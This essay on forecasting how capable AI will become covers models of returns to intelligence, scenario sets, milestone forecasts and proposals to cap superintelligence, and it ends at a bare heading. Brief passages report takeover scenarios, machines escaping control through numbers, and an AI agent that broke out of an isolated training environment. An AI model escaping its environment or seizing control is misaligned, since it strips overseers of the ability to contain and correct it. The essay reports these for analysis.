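AI has changed mathematics far more than it has changed the software business, although the same general systems work in both. Knowing how capable AI will become is therefore not enough to predict its effects on the world. A forecaster also needs a view on how much difference each further gain in ability makes, and the two views together determine the range of plausible futures.

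### An illustrative model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It measures a system's level in a unit that people can count, such as the number of expert researchers whose work the system could do. Suppose that

log effect = β × log level

The effect is how many times faster technology advances than it would with people alone, and β represents the returns to intelligence. Both logarithms are to base 10. If β is 0.3, a tenfold rise in level doubles the effect. If β is 0.05, the same rise increases the effect by about 12%.

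Suppose also that AI eventually reaches its ceiling, and that a forecaster thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to H orders of magnitude above human level. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is then H/√12 for the level and βH/√12 for the log effect.

| H (orders of magnitude) | β | Greatest possible effect | Standard deviation of log effect |
|---|---|---|---|
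| 2 | 0.3 | 4 times | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 63 times | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.3 times | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 2 times | 0.09 |

With β at 0.3, widening the range from two orders of magnitude to six triples the spread of futures. But if returns are low, even a wide range can produce a small spread. A forecaster who allows for six orders of magnitude and sets β at 0.05 gets half the spread of one who allows for two and sets β at 0.3.

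In practice, nobody knows β either. Suppose H is 6 and the forecaster thinks β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. The spread would be 0.09 if β were known to be 0.05 and 0.52 if it were known to be 0.3, but it is 0.53 when β is unknown, because uncertainty about β adds to the spread. Someone who only suspects that returns are low should therefore consider a wide set of futures.

Figures in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) give a rough idea of β for research. The paper measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could contribute as much. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold. Progress would then be ten times as fast as usual, which makes β about 0.36. When the paper allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the requirement rises to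 10,000-fold and β falls to 0.25. These conversions are crude because effort reaches its full size only at the end of the decade.

This unit counts copies as well as quality, so Ruth's machines could score many orders of magnitude higher on it without any one of them becoming much better than the best human expert.

### Two sources of spread

So far the model describes only how large AI's effects would be. It leaves out whether they would be good or bad, and people could use the same knowledge of viruses to make vaccines or weapons. A result in statistics called the law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For an outcome Y and a level L,

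Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | L]) + E[Var(Y | L)]

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first term on the right measures how much the average outcome differs between levels. The second measures how much outcomes vary among worlds at the same level, averaged over all the levels.

To compare the two, we can give each future a score equal to its log effect, with a plus sign if the power is used well and a minus sign if it is used badly. A tenfold effect then scores either 1 or −1. In the table, H stays at 6 and β at 0.3, and we assume the chance of good use is the same at every level.

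| Chance of good use | Variance from not knowing the level | Variance among worlds at the same level | Share due to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.39 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.91 | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.08 | 0% |

Even a forecaster who is 90% confident of good use would, on average, remove less than a third of the variance by learning exactly where the ceiling is. At 50% confidence, learning the ceiling would not change the expected score. The ceiling would still matter a great deal, because it sets the size of the possible gain and loss. If H were 2 instead of 6, every variance in the table would be a ninth as large.

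These results depend on the assumption that worlds at the same level differ more as the level rises. There is a good case for this because people with more power can do both more good and more harm. Fast progress may also lead to worse decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

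More capable planners should make fewer mistakes. That would reduce the variation in futures due to accidents, but planners with bad aims would also achieve them more reliably.

The chance of good use may also change with the level. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. For someone who agrees, learning that AI will reach that level would remove almost all uncertainty about the outcome, so the first source of spread is much larger than in the table.

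Power can also be arranged in many ways at the same level of machine intelligence. The philosopher Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, points out that "a future dominated by AI" could mean rule by machine-learning systems, by digital emulations of human brains, or by people who gradually upgrade their own brains. An AI might have about as much power as an elected government, or total power limited only by physics, which is far more than even North Korea's government has.

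### Would every surviving civilisation end up equally capable?

Over thousands of years, differences in capability might disappear. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that if research never effectively stops, civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions would then affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not the final list. For example, a civilisation that neglected batteries for a century might learn so much chemistry in the meantime that a student could invent them.

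Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run futures into four families:

- Extinction.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers again and again.
- A plateau, in which technology levels off at or not far above its present level.
- Posthumanity, in which the human condition changes radically, for instance because people live for more than 500 years or the population exceeds a trillion.

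The longer the period considered, the less likely it is that civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering throughout it. If each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in either extinction or a breakthrough to posthumanity, the chance that the pattern survives 50 cycles is about 8%, and for 100 cycles it is 0.6%. The pattern could last forever only if the chance of it ending shrank quickly enough. If that chance started at 5% and halved with every cycle, there would be about a 90% chance that the cycles never ended. But Bostrom sees little reason to expect a mechanism so finely balanced that it keeps causing collapse without ever causing extinction or allowing a breakthrough.

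A plateau might last longer, since a very stable government with powerful means of surveillance could choose to keep things as they are. Bostrom still thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely. The laws of physics seem to allow a posthuman condition, and if each step towards it is feasible, a long series of difficult steps would only delay it. To cause a permanent plateau, the obstacle would have to be one that nobody could divide into steps, such as building an enormously complex system that had to work the first time and whose parts nobody could test separately. It would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

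That leaves extinction and posthumanity. If the posthuman civilisations keep doing research, the conjecture implies that they all approach technological maturity, Bostrom's later term for having close to the greatest achievable technological capability. Capability would then no longer distinguish one surviving future from another, and the remaining differences would come from values and from how power was distributed. Bostrom stresses that having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone uses it.

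The argument requires Ruth to defend more than a levelling off that lasts 50 years, because over ten thousand years someone might find the better method that her machines had missed. Even a permanent ceiling on intelligence might not stop the change. Bostrom points out that if engineers could scan a human brain and run it on a computer, they could copy it in minutes or hours. The population of such minds could exceed a trillion even if none of them was cleverer than the person scanned.

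### Objections to convergence

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible yet too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even as research continued in other fields. Ord's point that two intelligence explosions could stall at different levels would matter here if the stalls were permanent. But a stall seems much less likely to last ten thousand years than ten, because somebody would have time to try another method.

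A more serious problem is that few civilisations may survive long enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers the possibility that civilisation almost certainly gets devastated at some level of technology. For example, home biology kits might let anyone with basic training kill millions of people. If such a level exists, most civilisations that get past it might be those that had already put dangerous technology under strict control. The survivors would then resemble one another in how they distributed power as well as in what they could do, so the second source of spread would also be smaller.

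Convergence could also come too late to undo earlier differences. Suppose one country reaches superintelligence a year before its rival and uses the year to take control of the world. The rival would eventually have developed the same technology, but it no longer exists as an independent country, so a brief lead has had a lasting effect on who holds power. One entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, a list an online writer brainstormed, describes an AI that spreads the values of 2027 across the universe before people realise how flawed those values were. Vinding adds that values could also become fixed in this way during slow growth.

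Vinding expects expansion into space to allow more variety, because distant regions would eventually be unable to affect one another. But variety within each future could make whole futures more alike. If a future contained 100 societies whose outcomes were independent, the standard deviation of its average outcome would be a tenth of a single society's. Futures would not become more alike in this way if one government had imposed its values everywhere before the expansion began.

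Values might converge as well. *60+ Possible Futures* includes an AI that improves itself and arrives at the same morality humanity would eventually have reached. If every sufficiently capable mind did this, neither capability nor values would distinguish the surviving futures. The argument about technology doesn't support this hope, however, because bad engineering makes a bridge fall down, but bad values may not stop a ruler from getting exactly what they want.

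In another essay, on chimpanzees and people, Vinding gives a reason to think that differences in understanding could lose importance long before technological maturity. Symbolic language took people from no science to a great deal of it, and that step can happen only once. People already predict the motions of the planets accurately and know how natural selection works, so Vinding thinks later improvements are likely to matter less than that step did. In the illustrative model, this means a low β at high levels.

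The argument is persuasive about basic understanding but much less so about what people can do with it. Biologists have understood the basics of evolution for more than a century, yet nobody can stop ageing. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Achieving such lifespans might not require any new idea as important as natural selection, but it would change human life more than most scientific revolutions have.

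### What the main scenarios leave out

Published scenarios differ in which futures they exclude and in whether a belief about AI's ceiling is the reason. *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, offers one of the clearest sets. In AI-Fizzle, progress soon stalls, or AI remains too expensive for most jobs. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI remains a tool but brings a revolution as large as the industrial one. It greatly reduces poverty in Futurama, while in AI-Dystopia it strengthens surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, machines become superintelligent and can improve without human help. They create a utopia in Singularia and cause human extinction in Paperclipalypse.

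An online summary, *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, arranges the worlds as a tree. The tree splits first on whether AI fizzles, then on whether civilisation recognisably continues. Each branch of the second split ends in a good world and a bad one, which corresponds to the second source of spread. Aaronson and Barak suggest that people living in the same future might disagree about whether it was Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

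The table compares their worlds with four other sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Levels they allow | Futures they exclude or consider unlikely | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four families | From today's level to posthumanity | Permanent plateaus and endless collapse | Very long timescale |
| Aaronson and Barak's five worlds | From an early stall to superintelligence | Superintelligence that remains a tool | Superintelligence comes with independence |
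| *AI as Normal Technology* | Far above today's AI, with no stated limit | Sudden transformation | Slow adoption |
| Forethought's century in a decade | Many orders of magnitude more research effort | Progress at the usual pace | High enough returns to research |
| AI 2027 | Far above people | An early levelling off | Fast self-improvement and a high ceiling |

Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases rather than trying to cover everything. Their five worlds include nearly the whole range of levels, but they also tie the level to whether machines are tools, as in the middle two worlds, or independent agents, as in the top two. This leaves out two possibilities that a belief about how intelligent machines can become does not exclude. One is a superintelligence that faithfully obeys a dictator, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among the main dangers. The other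 is machines that are no better than human experts but escape control through sheer numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely less on a ceiling to exclude futures than they might seem to. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, their main argument against sudden transformation is that people and organisations take decades to adopt new technology. According to O'Reilly, they don't expect even self-improving AI to be an exception. They do call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, but they don't claim that AI will stop improving once it reaches the advanced state they describe, and they say they don't know what would come after it.

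One reader of an interview with Narayanan thought it allowed for a very high level of machine intelligence. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that reading is right, "normal" refers to how gradually society changes and who remains in charge, and implies little about how intelligent the machines are.

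Narayanan and Kapoor assume low headroom in forecasting and persuasion, and Narayanan also seems to expect modest returns. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will be involved in most knowledge work, as the internet is now, and notes that the internet had only small effects on productivity. In the illustrative model, a small β would keep the spread narrow however high the ceiling was. The comparison with the internet is weak evidence about the highest levels, though, because the internet transmits people's work but does little of it.

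Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome, meaning that AI's effects are equally likely to turn out larger or smaller. They give no probabilities. Forecasters who share a median can still disagree about the extremes, so accepting their median does not commit anyone to a narrow set of futures. For example, a forecaster could think slow adoption is the most likely outcome and still give a sudden transformation a 10% chance.

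*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a very different conclusion without assuming a high ceiling for the intelligence of individual machines. Its conservative scenario assumes that companies can no longer enlarge training runs and that AI does not make software improve at an accelerating rate. Research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after machines match human researchers, because better algorithms and more chips let developers run more copies. The paper calculates that this would produce as much progress as more than 300 years at the current rate, before allowing for delays from experiments and equipment.

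Ruth could therefore accept a century of progress in a decade. The paper considers it unlikely that machines would match human researchers while technology continued at its old pace. That conclusion depends on the returns to research effort, which a sceptic should examine. The paper also averages progress across all fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. Such a decade would meet the paper's standard but change most people's lives much less than the last century did.

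The paper also widens the second source of spread by rejecting the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on whether AI shares human goals. Even if AI does share them, people could still fight over new weapons or resources in space, and they would have to decide whether digital minds deserve rights.

AI 2027 leaves the least room for Ruth's view. Machines become superintelligent in both of its endings. In one, competition between the United States and China continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down long enough to make their AI safe, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power over it. The endings differ in who controls the machines and in the machines' goals. Because both endings assume a high ceiling on intelligence, comparing them can't show how much the ceiling matters.

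Williams notes that a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, described AI's development up to 2026 surprisingly well. This is a good reason to take the early part of AI 2027 seriously. It is weaker evidence for the endings, because even an accurate forecast of progress so far is little guide to how far that progress will continue.

Limits on intelligence feature even less in longer lists of futures. *60+ Possible Futures* describes about fifty worlds with AGI, and only one is defined by such a limit. There, self-improvement levels off at an IQ of around 180, leaving AI very useful but far from godlike. Most of the others differ in the AI's goals or in who controls the AI. The count reflects what the writer found easy to imagine, so it can't be used to estimate probability.

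*Definitions for Conditions*, a set of definitions for building scenarios, treats capability as one of 15 dimensions. Choosing one option from each gives about 34 million combinations, many of them contradictory, and fixing the level of capability still leaves more than eight million. But the set defines the highest level as AI that improves itself in a sudden takeoff, so a slow climb to superintelligence has no clear place in it. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) sorts scenarios into only three groups. "Low" scenarios have small effects, "medium" ones have large effects without superintelligence, and "high" ones contain superintelligence that leads to outcomes such as utopia or extinction. A world with superintelligence but low returns, the last row of the first table in this section, would not fit any of these groups.

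People who rely on published scenarios may also overestimate how far apart the plausible futures are, because writers prefer extremes. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the way utopias and dystopias attract all the attention. Avin thinks the large space between them deserves more study. In the illustrative model, if the ceiling could be anywhere up to six orders of magnitude above people and β is 0.3, the standard deviation of the log effect is 0.52. A forecaster who considered only the two ends, and thought them equally likely, would get 0.9 instead.

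## How forecasts divide up the range

Scenario writers can choose to describe only extreme futures, while forecasters who give probabilities also have to cover everything in between. Their forecasts still seldom show how high they think AI could go, because the people who design the questions nearly always ask when AI will pass a named milestone. The answers don't cover what happens above the highest milestone on the list. Two forecasters could give the same date for every milestone up to the level of the best human experts and still disagree about how far AI could go beyond that level.

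### Milestones measured against human experts

The AI Futures Project uses one of the most detailed sets of milestones.

| Milestone | What AI has to achieve | Would Ruth's machines pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Yes |
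| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Yes |
| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional | No |

Every threshold depends on a comparison with people. Suppose the median professional scores 100 on some test and the best person scores 130. Superintelligence then begins at 190, and a system that scores 200 is in the same category as one that scores 2,000.

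The definitions have also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to match the best human AI researcher while working faster and costing little enough for a company to run many copies. Under the newer definition, a huge team of AIs might qualify even if none of them matched the best human.

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR sooner than anyone else in the group, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all, including Kokotajlo, now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

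Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, which they took to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027.
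- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold effect gave a median of February 2027.

These results are less independent than they look, since most of them rely on METR's report or on information from Anthropic. Each calculation also ends at its milestone, so a trend line that reaches the level of the best human researchers in July 2027 doesn't show where the trend will stop.

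Ruth could therefore accept the whole November update, expecting TED-AI in 2027 and very little improvement in any single machine after that. Readers of the news coverage could easily have missed this, because Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the new forecasts under a headline about "superintelligent AI" arriving as soon as next year. TED-AI would fall below the AI Futures Project's own bar for superintelligence, and much further below the bar set by Genewein and colleagues.

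*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report and includes a section titled "Time Until What?". Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Sorting these forecasts by date would not sort them by how capable each person expects AI to become, because a takeover might need only enough machines of moderate ability.

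### Why one group expects 2027 and another 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates more than twenty years later than the other forecast. It reports the views of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The two forecasts differ in several ways besides their dates.

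| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name of milestone | TED-AI | AGI |
| Ability required | Better than top human experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Range of work | Virtually all tasks | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Further requirements | – | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and recognised as AGI by most of the panel |
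| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The milestone is reached before 2100 |
| Date of forecast | 10 November 2026 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Result | 35–65% before 2028 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

The panel's dates are earlier than they would otherwise be because the question asked experts to assume that the milestone would come before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of its coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the chances fall to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These adjusted figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

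The two forecasts also look closer than they are because they require different levels of ability. The panel's experts were forecasting when AI would outperform nine professionals in ten, which is easier than outperforming the best, as TED-AI must. They would presumably have given TED-AI a later date. The write-up is not entirely consistent about the required level, since one of its footnotes describes a milestone of beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the one in the question.

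The panel's further requirements, however, could explain some of the delay. A company might keep a TED-AI for its own use, or the system might cost too much to run. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that began at 1,000 times the cost of human labour would meet the panel's limit in under four years. Persuading most of the panel might take a few more years, so these requirements are unlikely to explain a delay of twenty years.

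The timing of the polls also matters, because the panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's report. But the two groups were already far apart in the spring. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. The year's news seems to have moved the AI Futures Project's dates by a year or two, while the panel's dates would have to move by about two decades to match them.

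Most of the gap therefore looks like a real disagreement about pace. The panel's medians, 2047 and 2050, are 21 and 24 years after the poll. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions a historical tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the medians as precise.

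A single median also hides how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Anthropic found a similar gap between its staff and the American public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers did. Staff see the newest systems first, but they may also be more inclined than most people to believe in what their employer is building.

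Neither question covers abilities above the human range. People make Nobel-level discoveries every year, and a machine that does all of someone's current work scores 100%, no matter how much better than the person it does that work. Ruth could agree with the 91%.

### Questions about machines far above people

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The experts expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of general ability. That answer is now mainly of historical interest, but later surveys used a similar question.

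The largest survey with detailed results available here, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is old by the field's standards. It collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each received one of three questions about what might happen as machines reached or passed the human level.

| Question, in brief | Answers | Result |
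|---|---|---|
| If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will machines vastly better than people at all professions follow? | 282 | Median 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |
| On the same assumption, will technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast? | 298 | Median 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| If AI does nearly all research, could technological progress become more than ten times as fast in under five years? | 299 | 29% thought the argument likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely |

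Only the question about vastly better machines concerns how capable AI could become, and it mixes ability with cost. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". If costs fall fourfold a year, AI becomes about 1,000 times cheaper in five years without becoming any more capable. Ruth could therefore give a probability close to 100% for thirty years while expecting no machine to become much more capable than the best experts. Since the median answer was only 60%, many respondents were probably thinking about ability rather than cost, but we can't tell from the results how many.

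The thirty-year limit creates another difficulty, because it groups together two outcomes that are very different for someone interested in ceilings. A researcher who answers 60% leaves a 40% chance that vastly better machines will take longer than thirty years or never come.

The researchers thought a tenfold speed-up in technology was more likely than vastly better machines, over both two years and thirty years. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the groups should have held similar views. Some of the researchers presumably thought that large numbers of fast, cheap machines could transform research without being much cleverer than people. This position is coherent and close to Noah Smith's.

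The wording of such questions can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second should come no later than the first. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116. This 69-year difference between similar groups is three times the 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050, so wording could also explain some of the smaller gap.

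None of this makes the survey a bad one. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Its *FAQ* argues that this is normal or high for this kind of survey, and recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round from 2024, though that round came before nearly all of the progress in mathematics.

Some questions that seem to be about an intelligence explosion are about the pace of progress. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. That would be a threefold speed-up, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic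 was already about twofold. Such a speed-up would not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion, because AI could progress three times as fast for two years and then stop.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast AI's impact, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These probabilities come closer to measuring the spread of possible futures than any date does, but they don't distinguish Ruth's view from Karim's, because billions of cheap expert machines might also reach level 9 or 10.

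### What a record of underestimates can show

Forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
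|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
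| An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests, but had given the Millennium Prize problems only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

The errors went in both directions. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found a different set of forecasts fairly accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although AI did 20 percentage points better than expected on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. People who follow AI closely can evidently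 predict a test score a year ahead, but they have been much worse at predicting when AI would do something new.

This record is good evidence about how fast AI will progress, so a forecaster whose dates have been too late several times in a row should probably move the remaining ones earlier. But people who underestimated the pace of progress aren't necessarily underestimating how far AI can go.

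But AI would have beaten most of these forecasts whether its ceiling was near or far. Suppose someone thought in early 2025 that AI was equally likely to level off just above the best experts or far beyond them. Systems were still well below both levels at most work, so the ceiling would have had little effect on progress over the next 18 months. Suppose the chance of unexpectedly fast progress was 70% with the low ceiling and 80% with the high one. After seeing that progress, the person should raise the probability of the high ceiling from 50% to about 53%.

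Test scores are especially uninformative here because they have a maximum. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in nine months and can rise by only six more points, so they can't show how much harder a problem the same systems could solve.

The record rules out ceilings that AI has already passed. Anyone who thought language models could never solve a famous open problem was wrong, and should give less weight to similar arguments about other fields where a computer can check the answer. It is less clear what someone who expected the solution in 2054 should learn. They may have thought that progress would be slow, or that present methods would stall and a better one would take decades to find. Only the second belief was about a ceiling, and a survey that collects only dates cannot distinguish the two.

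### Asking about the range itself

A better question would leave out the date and ask for a level. The group of experts that Genewein and colleagues use to define ASI provides a unit. For example:

*Suppose AI research continues without restrictions for 100 years after AI first outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. Take a single copy of the best system at the end of that time and let it work on a problem for ten years at human speed. How many top experts, working together for ten years with 2026 technology, would it take to do as well?*

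Forecasters would give a low, a middle and a high answer, and could also answer that no number of people would be enough. Ruth and Karim might reply as follows:

| | 10% chance of a lower number | Even odds | 10% chance of a higher number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Karim | 100 | 100,000 | No number would be enough |

A survey that asked only for dates would have recorded these two as agreeing. Asking for three numbers also captures each person's own uncertainty, which made up half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Limiting the machine to one copy running at human speed separates the quality of its intelligence from its speed and the number of copies. A second version of the survey could remove those limits, and the difference in answers would show how much people expect from extra speed and copies alone.

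The question needs a separate answer for each kind of problem, because headroom varies so much between them. Karim might answer 100,000 for designing drugs and only 20 for predicting elections. Averaging the two would hide the difference between them, which is the most useful part of the reply.

Nobody who answers the long-range question will be alive to see whether they were right. Questions that resolve sooner could partly make up for this if they were about margins instead of thresholds. For example, Metaculus's team of bots finished the summer of 2026 just behind the professional forecasters. A forecaster could predict how far the bots will lead the professionals, if at all, in 2028, 2030 and 2032. If the bots took the lead and their margin then levelled off at three points per question, that would be evidence of a ceiling in this one field, and anyone who had predicted it would deserve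 more attention on the long-range question.

Researchers could also ask forecasters whether their answer would change if AI first outperformed top experts in 2028 rather than 2050. If most gave the same range for both dates, they would have no reason to revise that range on learning that the milestone was coming sooner.

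## Proposals to limit how intelligent AI becomes

When Ruth and Karim say how far AI could go in 100 years, they assume nobody stops the research. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on such research, and two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

A limit set by rule is less secure than a physical one, because a new government can change it, developers can evade it, and one country may enforce it while another does not. Such a rule also leaves many futures open. A law that capped machine intelligence slightly above that of the best experts would rule out Karim's world, but a government could still use millions of the permitted machines to watch its citizens.

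In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith lists it alongside progress in safety methods and the ability to judge risks. A limit on intelligence would also require good estimates of risk to decide where to set it and better safety methods to justify raising it.

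People close to the industry were discussing the idea before OpenAI published its version. In October, the journalist Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, had said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. The conference's rules prevented Newton from naming the speakers, who gave few details. Newton suggested that developers might have to stop using their best models for AI research, cap the number of copies a system can run, or not release models above a certain level. These limits would have very different effects. A cap on copies would let a single machine become as intelligent as physics allows, and a ban on release would let a company keep such a machine for itself.

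### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They think AI should give people as much power as possible and leave them in control of the future. For them this is a reason to keep building smarter AI and also a reason to limit how far superintelligence goes beyond people. They propose two principles:

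- Developers should agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits should change over time.
- Before passing each new threshold of capability, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

Altman and Brockman's main reason for proposing shared limits on superintelligence is that even if AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They imply that some of the danger would remain after researchers had solved alignment, the problem that many arguments for caution focus on, because people still could not follow what the machine was doing.

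Supporters of limits want shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of an isolated training environment in September. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The proposal gives no number for the first limit and names no one to check compliance or punish violations. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

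The phrase "relative to people" gives this reading some support, because OpenAI's limits would loosen as human abilities grow. If "people" means people using AI, each better system raises the limit for the next by making people more capable. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the tools that people are assumed to have, as Genewein and colleagues do with their experts. But Downes goes too far if developers take the second principle seriously, because a developer that could not show that its safeguards were sufficient would have to stop at the next threshold.

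### Perplexity as a threshold

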